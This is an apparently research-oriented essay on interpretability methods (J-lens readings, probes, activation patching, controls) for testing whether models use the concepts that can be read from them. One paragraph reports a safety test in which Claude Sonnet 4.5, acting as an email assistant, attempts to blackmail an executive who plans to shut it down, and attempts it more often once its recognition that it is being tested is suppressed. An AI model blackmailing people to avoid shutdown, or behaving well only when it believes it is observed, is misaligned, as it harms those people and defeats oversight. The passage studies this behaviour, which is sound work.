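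The model also seems to have combined "multiply by 2" into a single operation. The J-lens showed "doubled" as an intermediate, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping the first two numbers, 4 and 17, for others had almost no effect, while swapping the 7 made the expected new answer more likely but not the top output. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. The J-lens therefore shows the sum, 21, but little of how the model computed it.

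These results come from one arithmetic problem in two Claude models. The replication on Qwen did not reproduce the arithmetic results, and *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests that this may be because of an experimental mistake or because Qwen is less capable.

### One concept with different roles at different depths

A concept's effect can also depend on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either the country described or a different one. They kept 63 items on which the model did both tasks well.

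Removing the "France" direction between layers 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks, as expected if these layers prepare the output. Removing it between layers 38 and 54 had almost no effect when the model had to name the country, but when the model had to avoid naming it, the removal made it say "France" about five times as often. Disrupting a different country's direction by the same amount had a much smaller effect.

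The model apparently uses "France" in the earlier layers to determine what to avoid, whereas in the later layers "France" is a candidate for the output. A best-position score taken over all these layers would not distinguish these two roles.

The result also shows that one task is not enough to judge whether a concept matters. If the researchers had tested only naming, they would have concluded that "France" mattered little in the earlier layers. The model can probably name the country from other information in its vectors, but it needs the early representation to rule the country out.

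### Readable but not used

The clearest case of an unused concept comes from passages that never name the language they are written in. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight such passages with several tasks. In the example below, the passage is in Spanish, and they swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the question's tokens.

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
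| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If the model detected the change by comparing that sentence with the swapped concept, both would have been French and the model should have answered no.

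Across the eight passages, the language's name was readable at similar rates in all four tasks. The swap changed the answer in nearly every trial when the model had to name the language or infer something from it, but almost never when it had to continue the passage or detect a change. A score based only on these readings could not have shown which tasks used the concept.

To continue the passage or detect a change, the model must get the language in another way. It may represent the language outside the J-space, or it may get it from the passage itself. If the swap changed only the tokens of the question, the vectors at the passage's tokens would still contain "Spanish". Running the swap at every position would help distinguish these explanations.

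Gurnee and colleagues interpret the result as a difference between flexible tasks, where the model has to pass a concept to whatever operation the question requires, and automatic tasks, which the model handles through separate routes. The distinction fits their examples, but they acknowledge they can't predict whether a new task will use the J-space.

### What probes add to this picture

Probes, which are classifiers trained to recover some property from a model's vectors, can also detect information that the model barely uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the tree structure, and the bracket at the top of the stack, which must be closed next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect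 on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket at the top of the stack made performance collapse.

The paper concludes that the models use only the top of the stack. The two interventions are not quite comparable, because one removes directions from the residual stream and the other blocks an attention connection, which could also remove other information that passes through it. But removing depth and distance had no effect, which shows that the model can do the task without the directions the probes found.

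A probe's directions can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into many separate features, to compare the features a probe relies on with those the model's output is most sensitive to. Removing features in both groups changed the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. So a probe can be accurate mainly because of features that have little effect on what the model does.

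Wrong answers are another common source of evidence. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), models chose among about 50 candidates. When they chose wrongly, a probe on the last layer still identified the correct candidate 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The paper interprets this to mean that the information was present but not used.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example of why that interpretation needs more evidence. Suppose the correct label Z is either 0 or 1, and the model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of Z − 2. The score for option 1 is either −2 or −1, so the model always chooses option 0. It is wrong whenever Z is 1, even though Z can be recovered exactly from its scores.

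With R for the model's last vector, S for its scores and Ẑ for its choice, the general rule is

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once we know R. Information can be lost between the vector and the scores, or only when the model picks the highest score. A probe that beats the model's choice doesn't show which happened. To find out, researchers would have to decode the answer from both the vector and the scores on the same examples, and compare the results.

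The same caution applies to the addends that Brauer and colleagues found in DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, because the model may have used both numbers before making its mistake.

### Used but not readable

A model may be using information even when the lens doesn't show it. In the fixed-width passages, for example, Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right place although no numbers were readable in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a swap that replaced each number from 40 to 49 with the corresponding number from 60 to 69.

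When the question asked for the line's length, the swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When it asked for the first letter of that number, the answer changed from F (forty-six) to S (sixty-five). The first-letter result is more informative because the number is only an intermediate step. Over eleven passages, the answers to both questions reliably followed the swap, but in the continuation task the model's line breaks did not.

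The failed swap in the continuation task is weak evidence by itself, because the swap had little to change. The well-placed line breaks are stronger evidence that the model used the length in a form the J-lens doesn't show. The same information can therefore be outside the J-space in one task and inside it in another, depending on what the question requires.

The J-lens and probes can also give different results. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" became much more readable in the J-lens, but the output of a probe for Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed, barely changed. Real Python code did change that output. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while the word "past" ranked far down in the J-lens. The lens can therefore show a label that doesn't describe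 the text, or miss a property that the model has detected.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes and interventions gave different results in models that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the positions of the objects, but replacing the vectors there did not affect the prediction. In middle layers, replacing the vectors at those positions changed the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count. The layer where probes read the count best was therefore a poor guide to where the model used the information. According to the paper, an intervention alone shows that a position matters, but not what information it carries.

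### Removing most of the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out which tasks depend on J-space content in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those could simply stop the model from giving its answer.

When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. In ordinary text, the model's prediction changed much less at most positions. Where it did change, the model often gave a plausible but more generic continuation that no longer reflected the topic or setting.

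Gurnee and colleagues also tested fourteen tasks. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, or finding an answer in a given passage. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5's on tasks such as translation, analogies, summaries, trivia questions and sonnets. On grade-school maths problems, the model did much better if it could write out its reasoning. They suggest that the written steps replace intermediates that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

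The maths result supports the view that the J-space holds intermediates, but the results on other tasks are harder to interpret. Most of the unaffected tasks let the model choose from given options or copy from a passage, while most of the affected ones require it to produce new text. Trivia and multiple-choice questions can both test recall, yet performance fell only on trivia. The intervention exempts only likely next tokens, so it may also remove words planned for later in the output. Some of the losses in translations and sonnets could therefore come from removing planned words rather than intermediates.

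In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model processed the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses that described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses, compared with none before the removal.

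They conclude that recognizing the test was one reason the model behaved well. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* considers this result less reliable than the swaps on two-step questions. Removing these directions may just stop the model from writing that the situation is a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of silently recognizing the test from the effect of saying so. The spider question avoids this problem because the answer is the next token, so the model writes nothing before it that could affect the result.

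## Which tests would tell the readings apart in a new case?

If a lens shows a concept at some cell in a model that no one has studied this way, that result alone fits most of the five explanations. However, each explanation predicts something different about other cells, wrong answers, other questions and the effect of changing the vector.

| Explanation | Depth | Position | Wrong answers | Changed question | Intervention |
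|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad content | Early enough for later layers to use it | Often where the next token is something else | An error in the concept carries over to the answer | Present whenever the question requires it, whatever form the answer takes | The answer changes to the one the new concept implies |
| Output convergence | Strongest in the last layers | Strongest just before the model outputs the concept | Matches the wrong answer, not the correct one | Disappears when the model has to output something else | The new concept itself becomes the output |
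| Planned output | Often the middle layers | Well before the model outputs it | Matches the word the model later writes | Changes when the text has to end differently | The later word changes, and so may the words before it |
| Echo of the prompt | Earliest layers, then fading | At or soon after the word in the prompt | Same as for right answers | Disappears when a paraphrase avoids the word | The answer stays the same |
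| Unused association | Any | At or after the word that evokes it | Same as for right answers | Remains when the question no longer requires it | The answer stays the same, though the answer to another task may change |

Depth is the least reliable of these signs. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing a US city. At the last token, the J-lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of cases, as we would expect if the model takes two steps. For cities in other countries, the model used the country as an intermediate at the city token, where swapping it made the model give the new country's capital in 98% of pairs. But at the last token, the capital appeared as early as the country, or earlier, in 77% of cases. That order looks like a memorized shortcut from the city to the capital, and a researcher who relied on it would have dismissed the country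 as an intermediate.

Wrong answers are more useful because the correct value and the model's output differ. Suppose the model answers 81 to the question about tungsten and carbon. Under output convergence, 81 should appear in the last layers. If the model uses the addend it holds, an answer that is one too high should also often come with a 75 at the dots instead of a 74. A 75 by itself is weak evidence, since neighbouring numbers have similar directions. But if 75 outranks 74 mainly when the answer is one too high, the model probably uses that addend.

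In the running example, changing the question can separate the other explanations. If the question asks whether the sum is even, 80 becomes an intermediate instead of the answer. If the question asks for the number of letters in "tungsten" plus the atomic number of carbon, the answer is 8 + 6 = 14 and the model doesn't need 74. If 74 still appears at the dots, it is probably an association with "tungsten".

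### A proposed test with shared answers and shared addends

The following design is a proposal, and its outcomes are predictions. It addresses a weakness in Brauer and colleagues' filler transplants, which could not show whether an addend or a sum had been copied.

A donor with the same answer but different addends avoids this. Suppose the target question is tungsten plus carbon (74 + 6 = 80) and the donor question is bromine plus rhodium (35 + 45 = 80). The researcher copies only the cells that seem to hold the first addend from the donor's run into the target's run. If the model uses that addend, it should add the donor's 35 to the target's 6, moving the output toward 41. If the cells hold only the finished answer, the output should stay at 80. A shift toward 41 would be hard to explain unless the model had done a new addition, since neither question has that answer.

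An output of 80 is harder to interpret, because the model would also output 80 if the copied cells had no effect. A second donor, tungsten plus neon (74 + 10 = 84), helps because it shares the first addend with the target but has a different answer.

| What the copied cells supply | Output with bromine + rhodium | Output with tungsten + neon |
|---|---|---|
| The first addend | 35 + 6 = 41 | 74 + 6 = 80 |
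| The second addend | 74 + 45 = 119 | 74 + 10 = 84 |
| Both addends | 35 + 45 = 80 | 74 + 10 = 84 |
| The finished answer | 80 | 84 |
| Nothing the answer depends on | 80 | 80 |

The clearest evidence for a used addend would be outputs of 41 with the bromine donor and 80 with the neon donor. If the outputs are 80 and 84, the cells may hold either both addends or the finished answer. A subtraction target would distinguish these possibilities, such as tungsten minus carbon (68) with rhodium plus bromine (45 + 35 = 80) as the donor. The output should then move toward 10 (45 − 35) if the cells supply both addends, or toward 80 if they supply the finished answer.

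Reversing the target question gives an especially close donor. Carbon plus tungsten has the same words, addends and answer as tungsten plus carbon. If the copied cells supply only the first addend, the output should move toward 6 + 6 = 12.

A donor of the published kind, bromine plus carbon (35 + 6 = 41), would also help. With this donor, 41 should rise whether the cells supply the first addend or the finished answer, whereas with bromine plus rhodium, it should rise only if they supply the first addend. Comparing the two increases would give a rough idea of how much of the published effect came from the addend.

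A single dot can hold both addends. Brauer and colleagues let such a position count for both, which caused no problem because their donor and target shared the other addend. The bromine and rhodium donor changes both addends, so the researcher has to leave out shared positions. That may weaken the effect, since each addend is spread over several positions. When Brauer and colleagues used a stricter threshold, which selected fewer positions, the effect became less concentrated in the selected positions.

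There should be enough questions. Among the first 100 elements, 78 ordered pairs of different elements have atomic numbers that add up to 80. DeepSeek V3 answers about 24% of such questions correctly with filler, so this sum alone would give about 19 correctly answered questions and up to 342 donor-target pairs. The donor-target pairs reuse the same questions, so they are not independent observations.

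### Order of work

The order matters because researchers can otherwise adjust their choices until the result looks right.

1. **Fix the hypotheses.** Write down the predicted outputs (41, 80, 84 and 119 in this case) and the main measure before looking at any readings. Check that the model knows each fact separately. For one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues dropped facts that the model did not answer correctly in at least three of four attempts.
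2. **Choose the cells on separate questions.** A cell chosen on the test questions will look better than it is. Zahedi and colleagues checked this by choosing the best layer on a random half of their items and scoring the other half, which changed the success rates of their edits by at most five percentage points.
3. **Read the cells with two lenses.** In the questions about US cities, the J-lens showed the state at the city token from a median of layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. Changing that token's vector stopped affecting the answer at layer 25, so the logit lens alone would have suggested a much shorter period in which the state could matter.
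4. **Analyse wrong answers apart.** Use targets that the model answers correctly for the main test, so that the starting output is known. Then check in the wrong answers whether errors in the addends carry over to the sum.
5. **Intervene.** Run both donors on the same targets and the same cells.
6. **Check dose and specificity.** Vary the size of the change, and test whether it affects only the outputs that depend on the addend.

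### Choosing the direction and the measure

Transplants are a form of *activation patching*, which replaces activations in one run with activations from another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions. Copying activations from a run with the behaviour of interest into one without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore that behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary to maintain it.

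These tests can give different results for the same cells. A sum needs both addends, so if we copy only the cells for 74 into a run on iron plus neon (26 + 10), the best we can expect is 74 + 10 = 84. A researcher looking only for the original answer, 80, would wrongly conclude that the cells don't matter. Replacing either addend in the run on tungsten plus carbon, by contrast, should disrupt the 80. But if the model holds 74 in two places and needs only one, replacing a single copy may do nothing.

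A transplant can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a transplant into "The Colosseum is in" from "The Louvre is in" locates information about the landmark, while one from an Italian version locates information about the language. In the proposed test, both questions ask for a sum of atomic numbers, so the transplant can't show where the model represents "atomic number" or "plus".

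Using a second real question is better than adding random noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results can change with both the measure and the way researchers alter the prompt. It recommends replacing tokens with other tokens, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods make the model behave in ways it normally wouldn't.

For the measure, Heimersheim and Nanda favour the difference between the model's raw scores for two answers. With s(n) for the score of the number n just before softmax, this is

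s(41) − s(80)

Each layer adds its contribution to the residual stream, so this difference changes roughly in proportion to what a component contributes. Probabilities don't change proportionally, because adding 2 to a score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Ranks and accuracy change only when a score crosses a threshold, so they can hide partial effects. Brauer and colleagues report mainly ranks and changed answers, so raw scores would be a useful addition.

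The score difference also rises if the transplant damages the model, because damage tends to lower the score of the answer the model was confident in. The researcher should therefore compare 41 with 80 and with numbers that neither donor predicts, such as 43 or 52. If 41 and these other numbers all gain equally on 80, the transplant probably only disrupted the answer.

A more selective version, called *path patching*, changes only some of a component's inputs. In the filler, an addend at the second dot could reach the answer position directly or through a later dot that computes the sum. To test the direct route, a researcher could let only the answer position read the transplanted vectors, while the later dots read the original ones. If the output moves toward 41, the answer position reads the addend directly.

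### Controls

A *random-direction control* changes the same cell by the same amount as the intervention being tested, but in a random direction. On two tasks that required looking up a fact, Zahedi and colleagues' J-lens swaps produced the intended answer for 73% and 45% of pairs, while random changes of equal size did so for at most 1%. The swaps' effect therefore depended on the direction of the change.

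This control is easy to pass, however, because a random change barely affects any particular concept. In a space of 7,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.01. A stronger control changes something meaningful, such as the part of a concept's vector that lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues used this control when they replaced the item that the model was about to name. Changes along the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for changes of equal size along the remainder.

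An *unrelated donor* tests whether the transplant's content matters. If the donor is iron plus neon, the first addend is 26, so the output should move toward 26 + 6 = 32. If 41 rises just as much with this donor, the effect is not specific to bromine's 35. A donor from another task, such as finding the last letter of a capital, shows how much any foreign filler lowers the score of 80.

An *untouched-position control* copies other cells instead of the chosen ones. The copied region should be at least as large as the one in the main test, as it was in the published transplants, so that a weaker effect can't be due to a smaller change. Copying the target's own activations back into the same run is also a useful check. It should change nothing, so any change means there is a mistake in the code.

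To vary the dose, a researcher can copy only part of the difference between the two runs. With h for the target's vector and h′ for the donor's, the new vector is

h + λ(h′ − h)

where λ goes from 0 to 1. An effect at moderate doses is more convincing than one that needs a much larger change than the model ever produces itself. The effect need not grow smoothly. When Gurnee and colleagues mixed two countries at the input, the later layers switched abruptly from one to the other, and an addend might behave the same way.

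Specificity also depends on when the effect occurs. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked it to report what it noticed. They then added the J-lens direction for "lightning" to the vectors at the user's message. The model did not report lightning until the appropriate point in its reply, so the direction did more than make it say the word at the next opportunity. In the filler test, copying the 35 should likewise change the sum without making the model output 35.

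### When the answer does not change

Lincroft and colleagues, who explain patching to non-experts, describe an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That is one possibility, but the information may also have been both in the copied cell and elsewhere. They point out that researchers normally test many layers, positions and prompt pairs rather than relying on a single patch.

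Redundancy is especially likely in the filler test, because the answer position can retrieve 74 again from the target's question. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup components, which become active when researchers disrupt the components that normally do a task. In one study they cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A component's measured effect could therefore be less than a third of its normal contribution. This is another reason to use a graded measure.

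To test for redundancy, the researcher could stop the answer position from attending to the question and then repeat the transplant. If the output now moves to 41, the model had probably been using the question as a backup. The researcher needs to run the same block without a transplant first, because if the model can no longer answer 80, the block itself has broken the calculation.

The change may also come too late. Zahedi and colleagues copied the vector at a single token and layer between questions about Dallas and Oakland. Copying the city token's vector changed the answer at layer 24 or below but had no effect from layer 25 on. At the last token, the pattern was the reverse. They call this point the *handoff*, because the relevant information has by then moved from the city token to later tokens. A null result at the city token in layer 28 would therefore not show whether the model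 had used the state earlier.

A swap may fail because the lens's direction represents the word poorly. In tasks that asked for a word's opposite or its French translation, swaps along either lens's direction worked in at most 7% of pairs. Copying the word's whole vector worked in 80 to 88%, so the model did use information at that position. In layer 4, the J-lens ranked these words about 200th at their own tokens, while it ranked country names first or second. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse, and Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts keeps only what a word does consistently.

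When Zahedi and colleagues' swaps on fact questions failed, the model usually kept its original answer instead of giving a different wrong one. This would also happen if the model didn't use the concept. They therefore treat the whole-vector copy as a ceiling for what a swap can achieve. On the two fact tasks, the J-lens swap reached 79% and 62% of this ceiling while moving the vector by only 1 to 5% of its length. If a swap fails and the whole-vector copy succeeds, we can attribute the failure to the direction or size of the change. If both fail at every layer, it is more plausible that the model doesn't use the concept there.

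### When the answer changes as predicted

A direction for 35 might already contain part of the answer the researcher expects, as in the objection to the swap of "spider" for "ant". The researcher can check this by making the same swap of 74 for 35 in questions with different second addends. If the direction represents only 35, the output should move toward 41 when the second element is carbon and toward 45 when it is neon, rather than toward the same number both times.

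A more general worry is that the intervention creates a state the model would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius r, and take two points on its edge, (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

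√(r² + r²) = r√2

This point is outside the disc, although both coordinates came from natural activations. A swap carries the same risk because it changes only part of a vector. Copying a whole vector avoids the problem at that cell, but having bromine's number at the dot after a question about tungsten may still be an unnatural combination.

An unnatural activation does not always invalidate the result. Grant and colleagues call the divergence from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. They call it pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a route that produces the expected answer but that the model never uses on natural inputs. Which label applies can depend on the claim. The route may not matter if the claim is only that a change can control the output, but it matters if the claim is that the model normally uses the concept.

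In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect when an intervention works through a pathway that is inactive on natural prompts. They planted such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters, checked that they were inactive on all the natural test prompts, and switched them off to see which interventions had depended on them. An obvious check, measuring the distance from the changed vector to the nearest natural one, did worse than chance on a task about choosing "he" or "she" (AUC 0.21 to 0.46), because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked properly.

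Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They restricted each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then ran the model again. With D for the score difference between the two possible answers after the intervention, and D_r for the difference under this restriction, their measure is

max(0, sign(D)(D − D_r)) / median |D in natural runs|

A value near 0 means the answer does not depend on unusual neuron activity, and a value above 1 means such activity supplies more than a typical margin between the answers. To apply this to the proposed test, a researcher would need natural runs in which the model answers 41. Only 40 ordered pairs of elements have that sum, and the model would answer about ten of them correctly, so the other runs would have to come from different questions with the answer 41.

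The risk depends strongly on the type of intervention. Some researchers train a direction until changing it produces the expected answer. When Liu and Chen did this in models with planted pathways that were visible in single neurons, 81 to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. Directions trained on the unmodified models also activated the pathways when applied at up to four times their normal strength. In the unmodified models, no successful copy of a whole vector depended on unusual activity by their measure. These results favour copying whole vectors over training directions, and moderate strengths over large ones.

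However, their check caught 80 to 94% of the successes that used planted pathways visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that used pathways in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. The clean result for whole-vector copies therefore can't rule out hidden pathways of the second type.

The size of an effect can be misleading even when the effect runs through a natural pathway. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured for one component includes its interactions with other components, which depend on their state. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and copied activations, and are negligible where the model is close to linear between them. In the filler test, the effect of copying the activation at one dot may depend on the activations at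 the other dots. Researchers should therefore copy the chosen positions together as well as separately, and should not interpret the separate effects as shares of a total.

One successful transplant is still limited evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with tests that remove the component, and checking that the effect carries over to new kinds of prompts. For the addition test, one could remove the first addend's cells to see whether the model loses the sum, then repeat the transplants with counting sequences instead of dots and with people's ages at death instead of atomic numbers.
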